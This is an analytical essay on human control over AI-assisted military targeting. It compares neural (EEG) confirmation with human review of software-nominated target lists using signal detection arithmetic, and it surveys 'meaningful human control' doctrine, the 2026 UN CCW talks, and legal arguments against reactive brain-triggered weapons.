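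Brain signals could not show that a review was a real check. A rested and attentive officer could still have approved the school at Minab after reading the old military record, and an officer whose orders forbid refusals may be calm.

Monitoring reviewers for overload could even favour perfunctory approval. Confirming that a voice is male takes little effort, while comparing a nomination with satellite images and phone records takes a lot. If the system treated mental strain as a warning sign, it might reassign cases from careful reviewers to those who barely check. Designers would need to distinguish the strain of thinking hard from that of being unable to cope, and even then they would not know what the reviewer was thinking about.

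Gielas also suggests that logs of brain activity could help investigators tell an honest mistake from deliberate misconduct. A log might support a soldier's claim of exhaustion. But a soldier can be calm while acting carefully, carelessly or maliciously, so low stress is weak evidence of intent. The log might also draw attention to the soldier's condition and away from the commander who demanded the pace that caused it.

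Continuous monitoring could do soldiers considerable harm. Gielas acknowledges that it intrudes on private mental states and emotions and invites unauthorised surveillance and coercion. Consent is a weak protection when the superior asking for it controls promotions and postings. A soldier who agrees to monitoring for fatigue also hands over a recording that someone might later search for signs of fear, doubt or disloyalty, whether or not EEG can reliably reveal them.

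Some devices would also alter the state they detect. Bioethics Today's *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface* describes systems that detect overload or anxiety and stimulate the brain to correct it, without the user being fully aware of when or how. Anxiety about a nomination may be a sign that something is wrong with it, so a device that calmed the officer could remove a reason to refuse.

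An army that wants to know whether its officers check targets could use less intrusive methods than monitoring their brains, such as logging which files each officer opens. The logs would not prove that the officer understood the files, but they are more direct evidence of the quality of the review than a measure of stress is.

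## A worked comparison of the two checks on one target list

The number of wrong nominations that pass a check depends on its sensitivity and its threshold. Sensitivity is how well the check separates right nominations from wrong ones. The threshold is how much evidence is required for approval. An officer whose superiors press for more targets may start to approve doubtful names. This lowers the threshold but doesn't change sensitivity, because the officer knows no more about the names than before. A new satellite image could raise sensitivity.

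These ideas come from signal detection theory. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2025), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying it to people who oversee AI. They argue that effective oversight requires detecting errors reliably and intervening effectively. If every rejection stops a strike, only detection matters, and simple arithmetic is enough to compare the checks.

The usual measure of sensitivity, d′, is:

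d′ = z(share of right nominations approved) − z(share of wrong nominations approved)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 90 percent becomes about 1.28. An officer who approves correct and incorrect nominations equally often has a d′ of 0, no matter how strict or lenient they are.

### One thousand nominations

This section extends the invented example used earlier for the voice check to compare that check with others. Software again nominates 1,000 people as fighters and is right about 900 of them. The other 100 are civilians, which matches the error rate that +972 Magazine's sources gave for Lavender. A checker could recognise 20 of the civilians as mistakes from a photograph or a voice, for example because the person is a child. The other 80 look and sound like the fighters on the list.

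The army could check this list in four ways:

- Approve everything.
- Check one attribute, such as whether the voice is a man's. This catches all 20 visible mistakes and rejects no fighters.
- Use a neural check, in which a classifier confirms 90 percent of the people who look like targets and 10 percent of the visible mistakes.
- Review each nomination for ten minutes using other sources. This catches 70 of the 100 mistakes but also rejects 45 fighters.

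For the neural check, the sums are:

fighters approved: 900 × 0.9 = 810

civilians approved: 80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.1 = 74

| Check | Fighters approved | Civilians approved | Civilians as a share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| One attribute | 900 | 80 | 8.2% |
| Neural | 810 | 74 | 8.4% |
| Ten-minute review | 855 | 30 | 3.4% |

The neural check stops 26 civilians from being approved, six more than the one-attribute check, but it also rejects 90 fighters. Most of its rejections come from noise. Rejecting 116 names at random would have stopped about 12 civilians. The neural check's approved list is very slightly worse than that of the officer who only listened to voices.

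Making the classifier stricter hardly improves the list. Suppose it confirmed only half of the people who look like fighters and almost none of the visible mistakes. It would then approve 450 fighters and about 40 civilians, and 8.2 percent of the approvals would still be wrong. The approved list would contain fewer civilians only because it would be shorter. No threshold can reduce the share of wrong approvals below 8.2 percent, because the 80 civilians who look like fighters pass at the same rate as the fighters.

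This weakness might not show up in laboratory scores. The neural check has a d′ of 2.56 when tested only on people who look like targets and on visible mistakes, but 0.64 on the whole list. The ten-minute review has a d′ of 2.17 on the whole list, so a buyer who compared that with the neural check's 2.56 would choose the wrong check.

The ten-minute review does better because it uses other sources. The figure of 70 is assumed, not measured, and automation bias could lower it.

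### How many mistakes are visible

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a fifth of the mistakes are visible. If *v* is the visible share, the neural check approves 90 − 80*v* civilians along with its 810 fighters. When every mistake is visible, it approves 10 civilians, or 1.2 percent of the approved list, and beats the ten-minute review. When half are visible, civilians make up 5.8 percent of the list. When none are, they make up 10 percent, the same as if the army approved everything, but the neural check also rejects 90 fighters.

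If the review still catches 70 mistakes, the neural check matches it only when about 77 percent of mistakes are visible. That share was probably high in DARPA's lookout trial, where false alarms included birds and branches. It is probably low for a list of suspected fighters. A civilian whom the software wrongly lists as a fighter may look exactly like a target, because the mistake is about what he does or whom he works for.

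An American attack in Syria in 2019 may have involved a mistake of this kind. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes how Maven's software detected a vehicle that people watching the area had missed, near the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi during the raid on it. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat. Barakat said that the three were farm labourers going home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

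If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle. An operator looking for vehicles would presumably have produced a P300, and a commander could have taken it as confirmation. A longer look at the same picture might not have helped either, because someone would have had to find out who was in the vehicle.

### What speed does to the total

At ten images a second, an operator could see all 1,000 nominations in 100 seconds, much less time than the other checks take. This pace is realistic for short sessions, since *Exploring EEG for Object Detection and Retrieval* (2015) showed people 1,000 images at that speed before letting them rest.

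| Check | Time for 1,000 nominations | Civilians approved per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Neural, ten a second | 100 seconds | 2,664 |
| One attribute, 20 seconds each | 5.6 hours | 14.4 |
| Review, ten minutes each | 167 hours | 0.18 |

The last column assumes that the software never runs out of nominations and that each check keeps its accuracy:

civilians approved per hour = nominations checked per hour × share of nominations that are approved civilians

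Suppose the officer who listens to voices learns to check each target in ten seconds instead of twenty. The officer would then approve 28.8 civilians an hour instead of 14.4, but a commander who monitored only the error rate would see no change, because 8.2 percent of approvals would still be wrong.

Speed does not add mistakes if the list is fixed. The officer approves 80 civilians out of 1,000 whether the work takes six hours or three. The number of mistakes rises only if the army uses the time saved to approve more names, which is likely when superiors are demanding targets. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* describes how the supply of targets adds to this pressure, because the software generates more in a day than people could in a year and rapid authorisation follows.

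The extra names may also include a higher share of civilians. According to RUSI's commentary, models that analyse intelligence give a likelihood instead of a yes or no, so someone has to choose a threshold. An army that has used up its highest-rated names can get more by lowering that threshold. If the next 1,000 nominations include 200 civilians, and a fifth of these are again visible mistakes, the voice check would approve 800 fighters and 160 civilians. Across both lists, 12.4 percent of the approvals would be wrong, even though the officer had checked every name in the same way.

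A slow check also leaves time to learn from early mistakes. If the first strikes hit the wrong people and someone reports it, the army can stop and fix the list. A neural check of 37,000 nominations, the number +972 Magazine's sources gave for Lavender's list, would take about an hour. At the rates in the example, it would approve roughly 2,700 civilians as targets before anyone could investigate a single strike. Carrying out the strikes would still take time, so the army could correct some of these approvals, but only if someone reviewed them again.

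Slower checks need more staff. Thirty people doing ten-minute reviews could check 180 nominations an hour, the same number as one officer who spends twenty seconds on each name. They would approve about 5 civilians an hour as targets instead of 14. Thirty reviewers seems a modest number to prevent about nine wrong approvals an hour, if each approval may lead to the bombing of a home.

It is hard to tell what these effects have done in real wars. Shabibi's analysis of American strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm, and harm increased according to the article's headline. But the number of American strikes that Maven aided in Iraq and Syria remains classified, and a rise in harm could also come from looser rules or more strikes of every kind.

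### Assumptions that favour the neural check

The example assumes that the neural check has a clear photograph of every person, but a nomination based on phone records may not come with one. It also ignores the possibility that operators may respond differently to what they see if they know the software has nominated everyone on the list.

A hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent are generous for a single showing. If the evidence for targets and non-targets follows bell curves of equal width, these rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.965. In *Single-trial classification of neural responses evoked in rapid serial visual presentation*, Cecotti, Eckstein and Giesbrecht asked ten volunteers to look for people in scenes from a video game. At ten images a second, the AUC was 0.853 for one showing and 0.967 when they combined the responses to five showings. Showing the whole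 list five times would take over eight minutes, which is still fast.

If each image were shown once, a classifier that confirmed 90 percent of apparent targets would also confirm about 42 percent of the visible mistakes. It would approve 80 civilians in all, or 9 percent of the approved list. The result is almost the same if 42 percent is replaced with 39 percent, the share of unarmed people the classifier flagged in the experiment by Marathe and colleagues. Repeating the images would reduce the number of visible mistakes confirmed, but it would not help screen out the 80 civilians on the target list who look like fighters.

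Researchers disagree about whether accuracy falls at high speed. Cecotti and colleagues found no loss of accuracy at ten images a second compared with two. In *Speed of Rapid Serial Visual Presentation of Pictures, Numbers and Words*, Lees, McCullagh and colleagues (2019) found a lower AUC at five to ten items a second than at about three. Slowing to three a second would add only four minutes to the check. The effect of long sessions is a bigger unknown. The hourly figure for the neural check depends on Cecotti and colleagues' results holding for several hours, but they warn against assuming this because attention may fade.

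The most doubtful assumption is that the classifier stays accurate when 980 of the 1,000 nominations look like targets, because the P300 weakens as targets become common. *Extended Recurrence Plot Analysis and its Application to ERP Data* (Marwan and Meinke, 2002) tested a new method for finding the P300 in single responses from participants who were counting high tones. The method worked for 26 of 31 responses when a tenth of the tones were high, but it did not work when nine-tenths were. The experiment used tones rather than photographs, but it suggests that the classifier may be less accurate on a list made up mostly of targets.

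The classifier could even get the answers backwards. Di Russo (2016), in *Effect of target probability on pre-stimulus brain activity*, had people respond to one kind of item and hold back for another. The P300 was larger for whichever kind was rare. On the invented list, the rare items are the 20 visible mistakes, so a classifier trained on rare targets might confirm the children and reject the fighters. Retraining it on lists that are mostly targets might fix this, but the 90 and 10 percent figures would then need new evidence. People who press buttons also answer faster and make more errors when targets are frequent, so the officer in the example might miss some of the 20 too.

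Spacing targets further apart might get around the rarity problem. *Updating P300* (Polich, 2007), a review of the research, concludes that the time between targets matters more than how common they are. With six to eight seconds or more between targets, the effect of rarity disappears, and people produce a P300 even when every item is a target. This would help only if the visible mistakes produced a weaker response. Showing 1,000 nominations at that pace would also take about two hours, and an operator with six seconds for each photograph has plenty of time to press a button instead.

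## What meaningful human control requires

By 2013 the British government was promising that its weapons would always be under human control. The campaign group Article 36 replied that this meant little until the government explained what kind of control it had in mind, and called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The word "meaningful" excludes arrangements in which a human is present but contributes nothing. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes developed the idea in a 2016 briefing paper for the group. They argued that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without a clear awareness of what is happening, does not control the weapon in any substantive sense. Their example is close to the perfunctory approval described eight years later in reports about Lavender.

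Roff and Moyes also set out what control requires. The technology has to be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its user needs accurate information about the weapon, the surroundings and the intended result, as well as time to judge and intervene, and someone has to be accountable. Later accounts mostly reorganize these requirements, but they disagree about when a human has to judge and how much a machine may do afterwards.

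Diplomats took up the phrase "meaningful human control" in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Informal talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014. States then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which first met in 2017.

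### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, gave the debate its best-known scale in *Staying in the Loop* (2016). It runs from the most human control to the least:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software offers a list of targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target and a person has to approve it before the attack.
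4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
5. Software selects a target and attacks it without any human involvement.

For Sharkey, deliberation means the person knows the situation around the target, can notice changes since the attack was planned, has time to think about whether the attack is necessary and whom else it might harm, and can call it off quickly. Choosing targets from a list can also be acceptable if the person deliberates in this way. He rejects merely approving a machine's choice because it encourages automation bias.

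He bases this on a distinction in psychology between deliberate reasoning and fast, automatic reasoning. When people reason automatically, they suppress doubt, favour what they already believe and ignore missing evidence. An officer reasoning this way would not wonder why a file on a military building contains no recent photograph.

The experiments on automation bias support Sharkey's concern, but the size of the effect varies too much to show that approval always fails. His levels describe who proposes a target and who responds, which is a poor guide to how well anyone judges the target. The ten-minute review in the invented example has the same level as the check by the officer who only listened for a man's voice. An officer who takes the top forty names from a ranked list without opening a file ranks one level higher than both. Sharkey would not accept that officer's choice as deliberation,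 so his conditions for deliberation are more useful than his numbered levels.

### Reasons, people and exceptions

Suppose an air force launches a drone that circles over enemy territory for up to six hours and dives on any radar whose signals match those of an enemy air-defence battery. The operator doesn't know which radar it will hit. Weapons roughly like this exist, such as Israel's Harpy, which Sari (2026) mentions in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The drone is at the bottom of Sharkey's scale, but its place in other accounts of control is less simple.

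Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), adapting a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the enemy parks a radar beside a hospital, the operator has a strong reason not to attack it. A drone that senses only radar signals would attack anyway, so it fails to track that reason. Confining the drone to empty desert might solve the problem, because that reason would not arise there.

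The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Naming a responsible person on a form does not satisfy this condition. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" in 2003 was easy to identify, but did not realise that the order would let a battery fire by itself.

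The main advantage of these conditions over a scale of positions is that they can show when a human is in the loop but makes no difference. They are harder to measure, however, and commanders and lawyers may disagree about which reasons are relevant. Nor would a system that faithfully carried out a commander's wish to kill civilians really be under meaningful control. An evaluator can still test tracking in part by changing a fact that everyone agrees should matter, such as whether the target has surrendered, and checking whether the attack stops.

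Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini are more concerned with who should decide how much control is enough. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), they give the human three roles: to prevent a malfunction or mistake from becoming an unlawful attack, to be someone a court can hold responsible, and to ensure a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. They would let the required level of control vary with the weapon and the setting, but the stricter levels would apply by default, and states could relax them only for exceptions listed in an international agreement.

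The air force therefore could not exempt its own radar drone by declaring it reliable. Amoroso and Tamburrini justify this caution by citing uncertainty about how autonomous weapons will behave. But a harmless use would remain forbidden until states agreed to allow it, and at the 2026 talks these states struggled to agree even on which verb to use.

Jonathan Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) is closer to a commander's checklist, and Koecke later used it to analyse neural weapons. For the radar drone, its main elements would work roughly as follows:

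- Awareness: the commander knows how the drone recognises a radar and what else is in the area.
- Choice of weapon: the commander has a good reason to use this drone instead of, say, a missile aimed at a known battery.
- Control of context: the commander limits where and for how long the drone searches.
- Prediction: the commander can foresee what it is likely to hit and with what effects.

Kwik adds accountability for the result. Most of this work happens before launch, so the commander could satisfy the model without watching the drone dive. The elements also depend on one another. A commander who does not know that civilian airports in the area use similar radars cannot predict much, even if the flight plan tightly limits the drone.

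The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks that human control alone is not enough. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports requirements for human judgment and control, realistic testing, and predictable and reliable targeting. It also proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, and restricting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. These targets remain military, while a civilian bus that soldiers borrowed in the morning may be carrying civilians again by the afternoon.

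Under these proposals, the radar drone could be lawful if its effects were predictable enough, but a similar drone that targeted people would be unlawful however carefully its operator planned the mission. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering fighters.

### Judgment before the attack

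The United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, instead requires designs that let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. American officials have explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the weapon, the mission and the surroundings. They have also said that judgment does not require manual control, and that a commander can exercise it when deciding where, when and why to use a weapon.

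A weapon can satisfy this wording by allowing people to exercise judgment, even if they don't do so in a particular case. Other parts of the directive do require the people who authorise or operate these weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war. But the directive sets no minimum time or amount of information for a decision, which helps explain ARI's complaint that nobody has defined the phrase.

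The current version, dated 25 January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after someone has switched it on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Sari). According to *So just what is a killer robot*, the 2012 version had "a human operator" instead of "an operator". The change matters less than it might seem because the newer version defines an operator as a person. The newer version also has a category of semi-autonomous weapons, which are intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

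The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood defends the idea behind this approach, which is that limits people set beforehand can provide enough control without a human at the moment of attack. Armies have long relied on such limits. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell, and a commander who sends a patrol into a valley does not approve each shot. If the radar drone's operator has good reason to believe every matching radar in the area belongs to the enemy, a person who glances at each one just before impact may add little. For a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, that person might only add a dangerous delay.

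The argument holds only if the limits rule out the unlawful targets that a later judgment would have ruled out. They may do so for radars in a desert, where almost anything that fits the description is a lawful target. They usually can't for suspected fighters, because a geographic boundary doesn't distinguish a fighter from a civilian with the same name, and a fighter who was a lawful target at launch may have surrendered by the time the weapon finds him.

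The limits also weaken over time. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of a debate in Geneva, Ireland's delegate warned that an operator's assessment of a target degrades the longer a system operates. The drone's operator may know the area well at noon but much less well by six, after refugees have moved in.

Sari raises a related legal problem. The duty to verify a target has four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the law permits an attack on such a target, and identifying the particular person or object. An operator who knows only the category of target cannot do the last part before launch. The ICRC suggests that the operator must complete verification before activating the weapon, but Sari argues that the duty continues until someone or something has identified the actual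 target. Sari considers how people and machines might share this work, so a human would not necessarily have to be involved at the moment of attack. But a commander who relies on limits set in advance must still explain how the remaining verification will happen.

### The UN talks

In 2023, CCW states told the GGE to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, led this work using a "rolling text", which he revised after each round of talks. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate from that text, and a year later the number of supporters had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

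The draft of December 2025, published as the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The qualifier "context-appropriate" resembles the American "appropriate levels" more than Article 36's "meaningful", but the draft also described what states should do:

- have a human assess the legal obligations
- limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks
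- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time
- train its users, and reduce automation bias as far as possible

Later negotiations weakened the text. In August 2026 the ICRC urged states to keep a requirement that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The group adopted its final report on 4 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms human control and judgment but omits those four requirements and references to ethics. The omission is a serious loss for anyone who wants a testable standard of control. One delegate had explained during the talks that a system needs to be predictable and explainable enough to inform the human's judgment, according to another United Nations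 transcript.

States also interpret the remaining text differently. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey stated just before the adoption that references to "control and human judgment" create no new legal standards and do not require constant, direct human control. A week later, at a meeting to prepare the CCW's Review Conference, Russia called human control important but wanted states to choose its forms and methods themselves. Austria found the report "quite below our expectations" and complained of last-minute changes by a few delegations. Both statements are in the meeting's transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. States therefore agree more on the wording than on what an army has to do to comply with it.

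The Review Conference met in Geneva in November. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account by a supporter of such rules, a clear majority initially supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning on the last night, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three diplomats had replaced them with weaker wording.

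On 21 November, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose content and legal status remain open. Because this requires consensus, any state can block the result. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition. The September report is still the most detailed text CCW states have agreed on, but it is not a treaty. Existing law continues to bind these states.

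### Does a brain response count as intervention?

The September report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and attack a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Its requirement for control and human judgment applies to these systems. A developer could therefore have a reason to add the smallest human contribution that counts as intervention. If that contribution took a weapon outside the definition, the report's requirement, which demands much more of the human, would not apply to it.

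The main definitions differ in how they describe the human contribution that an autonomous weapon lacks:

| Definition | What the weapon can do without |
|---|---|
| Pentagon directive, 2012 | "further intervention by a human operator" |
| Pentagon directive, 2023 | "further intervention by an operator" |
| ICRC | "human intervention" |
| UN draft, December 2025 | "intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks" |
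| UN report, September 2026 | "intervention by a human being operating the system" |

None of these phrases specifies what a person has to do to intervene. Koecke's hypothetical armed vehicle, which fires when a computer detects a soldier's brain response to a target, shows why this matters. Its manufacturer could argue that a human operates the system, and that the gun doesn't fire until a signal arrives from the soldier's brain. If intervening only means being a necessary cause of the attack, the vehicle isn't autonomous.

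That reading stretches the word "intervene" too far. To intervene normally means to do something that changes what would otherwise happen, and the soldier does nothing between seeing the image and the shot. The soldier could look away or stop paying attention, but cannot consider a particular target and withhold the response to it. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems (AWS)*, a presentation on the law and ethics of these weapons, Peys (2025) explains "without human intervention" as meaning that the user does not choose the specific target or the precise timing. The soldier in the vehicle chooses neither. Someone else may have set the category, and the classifier's threshold determines when the gun fires.

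In the same United Nations transcript as Turkey's statement, the chair explains that the definition still treats a weapon as autonomous if people set only a category of targets and the system determines which objects within it to attack. This counts against the manufacturer's possible answer that the soldier chose the targets in advance by agreeing to look for enemy trucks. A different rule applies when the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. According to the United Nations transcript of the earlier debate, Bangladesh wanted the wording to make this clearer and argued that human control "should not end with defining a category of targets".

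A reflexive click is harder to rule out as intervention. Suppose software marks a vehicle and an operator clicks "approve" half a second later without checking anything. The click is a voluntary act aimed at a particular target, and the operator could have withheld it. It would be strange to deny that this is intervention, although Roff and Moyes would not consider it control. The definition sets no minimum for how much the operator must know or how long they must think, so a weapon that cannot fire without the click probably falls outside the definition.

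The word "capable" closes part of this gap. The chair recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function. If the armed vehicle has a setting that skips the soldier's confirmation, it can attack without intervention, so it would meet the definition even if the soldier normally confirmed targets with an EEG cap or a click. Patriot had such an automatic mode. It is uncertain how many weapons the definition covers, because engineers could probably remove the confirmation step from many of them by changing some software, and the states that accepted the definition probably did not all mean to include every such weapon.

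The UN definition of autonomous weapons may not cover software that only nominates targets. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, concluded that an earlier version would not cover AI decision-support systems, and Sari also distinguishes these systems from autonomous weapons. But the September report dropped the requirement that the components be "functionally integrated" and requires only that they operate together. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Sari, this could bring looser networks of sensors, software and weapons within the definition, although the chair maintained that the meaning had not changed. Even under the broader reading, a person who orders each strike would still be intervening.

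A weapon outside the definition is still subject to the law of war and, for states bound by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, to a weapons review. But the label can affect how much scrutiny it receives. The Pentagon's directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but generally exempts semi-autonomous ones. A developer who persuaded the Pentagon that a P300 counts as an operator's selection of a target might avoid that review for the armed vehicle.

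### Tests for a human confirmation

Human intervention alone is therefore too weak a test of control. Scholars and the ICRC have proposed stricter standards, and several of their criteria also appear in *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper by the German Bundestag's research service. The paper lists information and understanding, predictability, monitoring, effective means of intervention, and attribution of responsibility.

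These standards yield six tests for a person who confirms a machine's nomination. Most concern whether the person is able to judge, and responsiveness to reasons comes closest to testing whether they actually do.

- **Information:** Does the person have facts about this target from a source that could show the nomination to be wrong?
- **Time:** Can the person examine those facts and think about them before the attack, given how many other nominations are waiting?
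- **Understanding:** Does the person know what the machine detects, how it goes wrong and what their confirmation will set in motion?
- **Power to refuse:** Would a refusal stop the attack, and can the person refuse without being punished for it?
- **Responsiveness to reasons:** If a fact that should matter were different, such as the target having surrendered, would the confirmation and the attack change with it?
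- **Predictability:** Can the person foresee what the weapon will hit, and whom else it is likely to harm?

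## Whether neural confirmation meets the standards

Koecke makes the most detailed legal case against a weapon that fires on an evoked brain response. She conducts a weapons review of her hypothetical unmanned vehicle with a machine gun. Its operator is a soldier with a neural implant instead of an EEG cap. An implant would give the computer a clearer signal, but the legal argument is the same.

The review covers the soldier as well as the gun. Anyone who captures a rifle can fire it, but the vehicle's gun works only with the brain of the soldier connected to it. Koecke therefore treats the soldier as part of the weapon system, though still a combatant who has to obey the law of war. The rest of her argument has four steps:

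1. When the gun fires on an evoked response, the soldier does not control the "moment of command", when the computer sends the order to fire.
2. Meaningful human control requires a chance to veto that order.
3. Testing the soldier and the computer beforehand cannot replace this chance.
4. Without it, nobody can rely on the weapon to spare civilians, so it is unlawful from the outset.

Koecke uses "meaningful human control" as shorthand for being able to apply the rules on targeting. She finds that the soldier could meet most of Kwik's conditions. The soldier could learn from simulator practice which scenes and states of mind lead to errors. The soldier could also switch the interface off when it is unsuitable, or limit how many targets the gun may engage in a given time. But the soldier could not cancel a particular shot, because the gun fires on the first sign of the soldier's reaction.

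An army might use the simulator to argue the opposite of step 3. It could compare a soldier's brain responses with their later considered judgments and count near-perfect agreement as control. Koecke rejects this because Additional Protocol I requires "constant care" to spare civilians, a duty that continues after testing. Armies must also take feasible precautions, and an obvious one is to let the same soldier decide consciously. She grants that an autonomous weapon might outperform people, but argues that a reactive interface can at best match the person connected to it.

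Koecke finds a deliberate mental command lawful, because a soldier who has to imagine pushing a button can first hesitate and look around. She borrows an example from Sharkey, in which a man without a uniform fires a rifle near a platoon. He looks hostile, but he has just shot a wolf that took one of his goats. A soldier who waits a few seconds may see the wolf, but by then the reactive gun may already have fired.

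She is a little too quick to approve of deliberate commands. The computer might register a stray thought as a command, for example if the soldier imagines pushing the button while still deciding whether to push it. A weapons review would have to measure how often that happens before treating the interface like an ordinary trigger.

### Control over the moment of command

Koecke says that the evoked response comes before the soldier is aware of the target. Researchers dispute this, and a computer that needs up to a second of EEG might fire well after the soldier has noticed the target. But a soldier who has no way to stop the gun cannot act on what he notices, so the first step of Koecke's argument holds whether or not she is right about the timing.

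She may still put too much weight on one moment. In an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Regan on AI-Enabled Weapons and the Law of War* (2026), Mitt Regan of Georgetown University argues that debates about AI weapons focus too narrowly on the final moments of targeting and neglect the people, machines and rules involved at earlier stages. The strike on the school at Minab supports his argument, because the mistake was in a years-old record. The campaign group Article 36, by contrast, wants to protect "moments of morally engaged human decision-making". Both can be right, because better records would have helped at Minab but cannot show a soldier that the man on the screen has just dropped his rifle.

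An artillery crew cannot recall a shell, so a veto after firing cannot be necessary for every weapon. But the crew does decide when to fire, so Koecke's second step is most plausible as a requirement that someone can withhold an attack before it starts.

Even then, her conclusion does not extend to every reactive weapon. If the same kind of interface controlled a ship's gun that could fire only at incoming missiles over empty sea, a false alarm would waste ammunition, and the limits set beforehand would protect civilians better than a sailor's veto. Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to determine whether the law would prohibit a weapon "in some or all circumstances", so a review could approve this use and forbid the armed vehicle. Koecke acknowledges that some lawyers would assess precautions for each attack separately. On their view, an army could lawfully develop the vehicle but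 would have to take care when using it.

Her claim that the interface can at best match the soldier may also have an exception. In the drone-search experiment by Baker and colleagues, when an AI misled participants, their pooled EEG was more accurate than their own answers. This is weak support for firing on EEG, since the researchers proposed using it only to prompt a second look.

### A delay before the shot

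An engineer could make a veto possible by delaying the gun, although Koecke considers one impossible because the soldier cannot intervene before the brain responds. The screen could freeze on the flagged image for two seconds, and the gun would fire unless the soldier pressed a button. Afina (2019), in *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology*, calls for a fail-safe in military interfaces and an unconditional power to override them. A long enough delay might make the weapon lawful by Koecke's own standard, which requires supervision and a chance to intervene.

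The length of delay needed depends on what the soldier has to find out. In the experiment by Marathe and colleagues, people took about half a second to press a button after an armed person appeared, so a one-second delay would leave about half a second for thought. That may be enough to notice that what looked like a rifle is a broom, but not to find out why a man fired a rifle. The stream of images would also have to stop during the delay. Koecke's example shows two to five images a second, so a two-second delay would otherwise bring four to ten more, some of which might start their own countdowns.

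A delay also makes firing the default. If the soldier is distracted or assumes that the computer is right, the gun fires. Sharkey ranks systems with a timed veto below those that wait for approval. An army willing to wait two seconds could instead require the soldier to press a button to fire, which takes less time and does not treat inattention as consent.

### Soldiers under fire

One reply to Koecke is that soldiers under fire do not deliberate either. A soldier who sees someone raise a rifle may shoot within a second, and Koecke accepts that people in the heat of combat do not reason through the law. If those shots can be lawful, it seems odd to condemn a gun because its operator did not deliberate.

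But a soldier with a rifle shoots this fast only when the danger seems to require it, and can watch a distant figure for an hour. The reactive gun works at emergency speed for every target. The soldier can also sometimes hold fire at the last instant, which the interface prevents.

The operator in Koecke's example isn't in the vehicle. If the operator waits, the army might lose the vehicle, and sometimes nearby troops might die, but the operator is usually not in danger. The best excuse for a snap decision, that the soldier making it would otherwise have died, therefore usually doesn't apply.

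### Brains and computers

Koecke writes that the brain reacts to a target "much faster than any computer could", a claim that comes from Noll's *Weaponising Neurotechnology* (2014). Noll, a law professor at Lund University, writes that people can detect and classify targets in 200 milliseconds, but gives no source for the comparison with computers. He also describes a jet whose sensors detect an incoming missile and release decoys without waiting for a human, so computers were already faster at some tasks.

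The claim no longer holds for recognising ordinary objects. Detection software on a single graphics processor can label a video frame in a few hundredths of a second. In CT2WS, the software examined the view before the operator saw any of it, so the operator's brain could not have responded first. A neural weapon's computer also needs time to record and classify the brain response.

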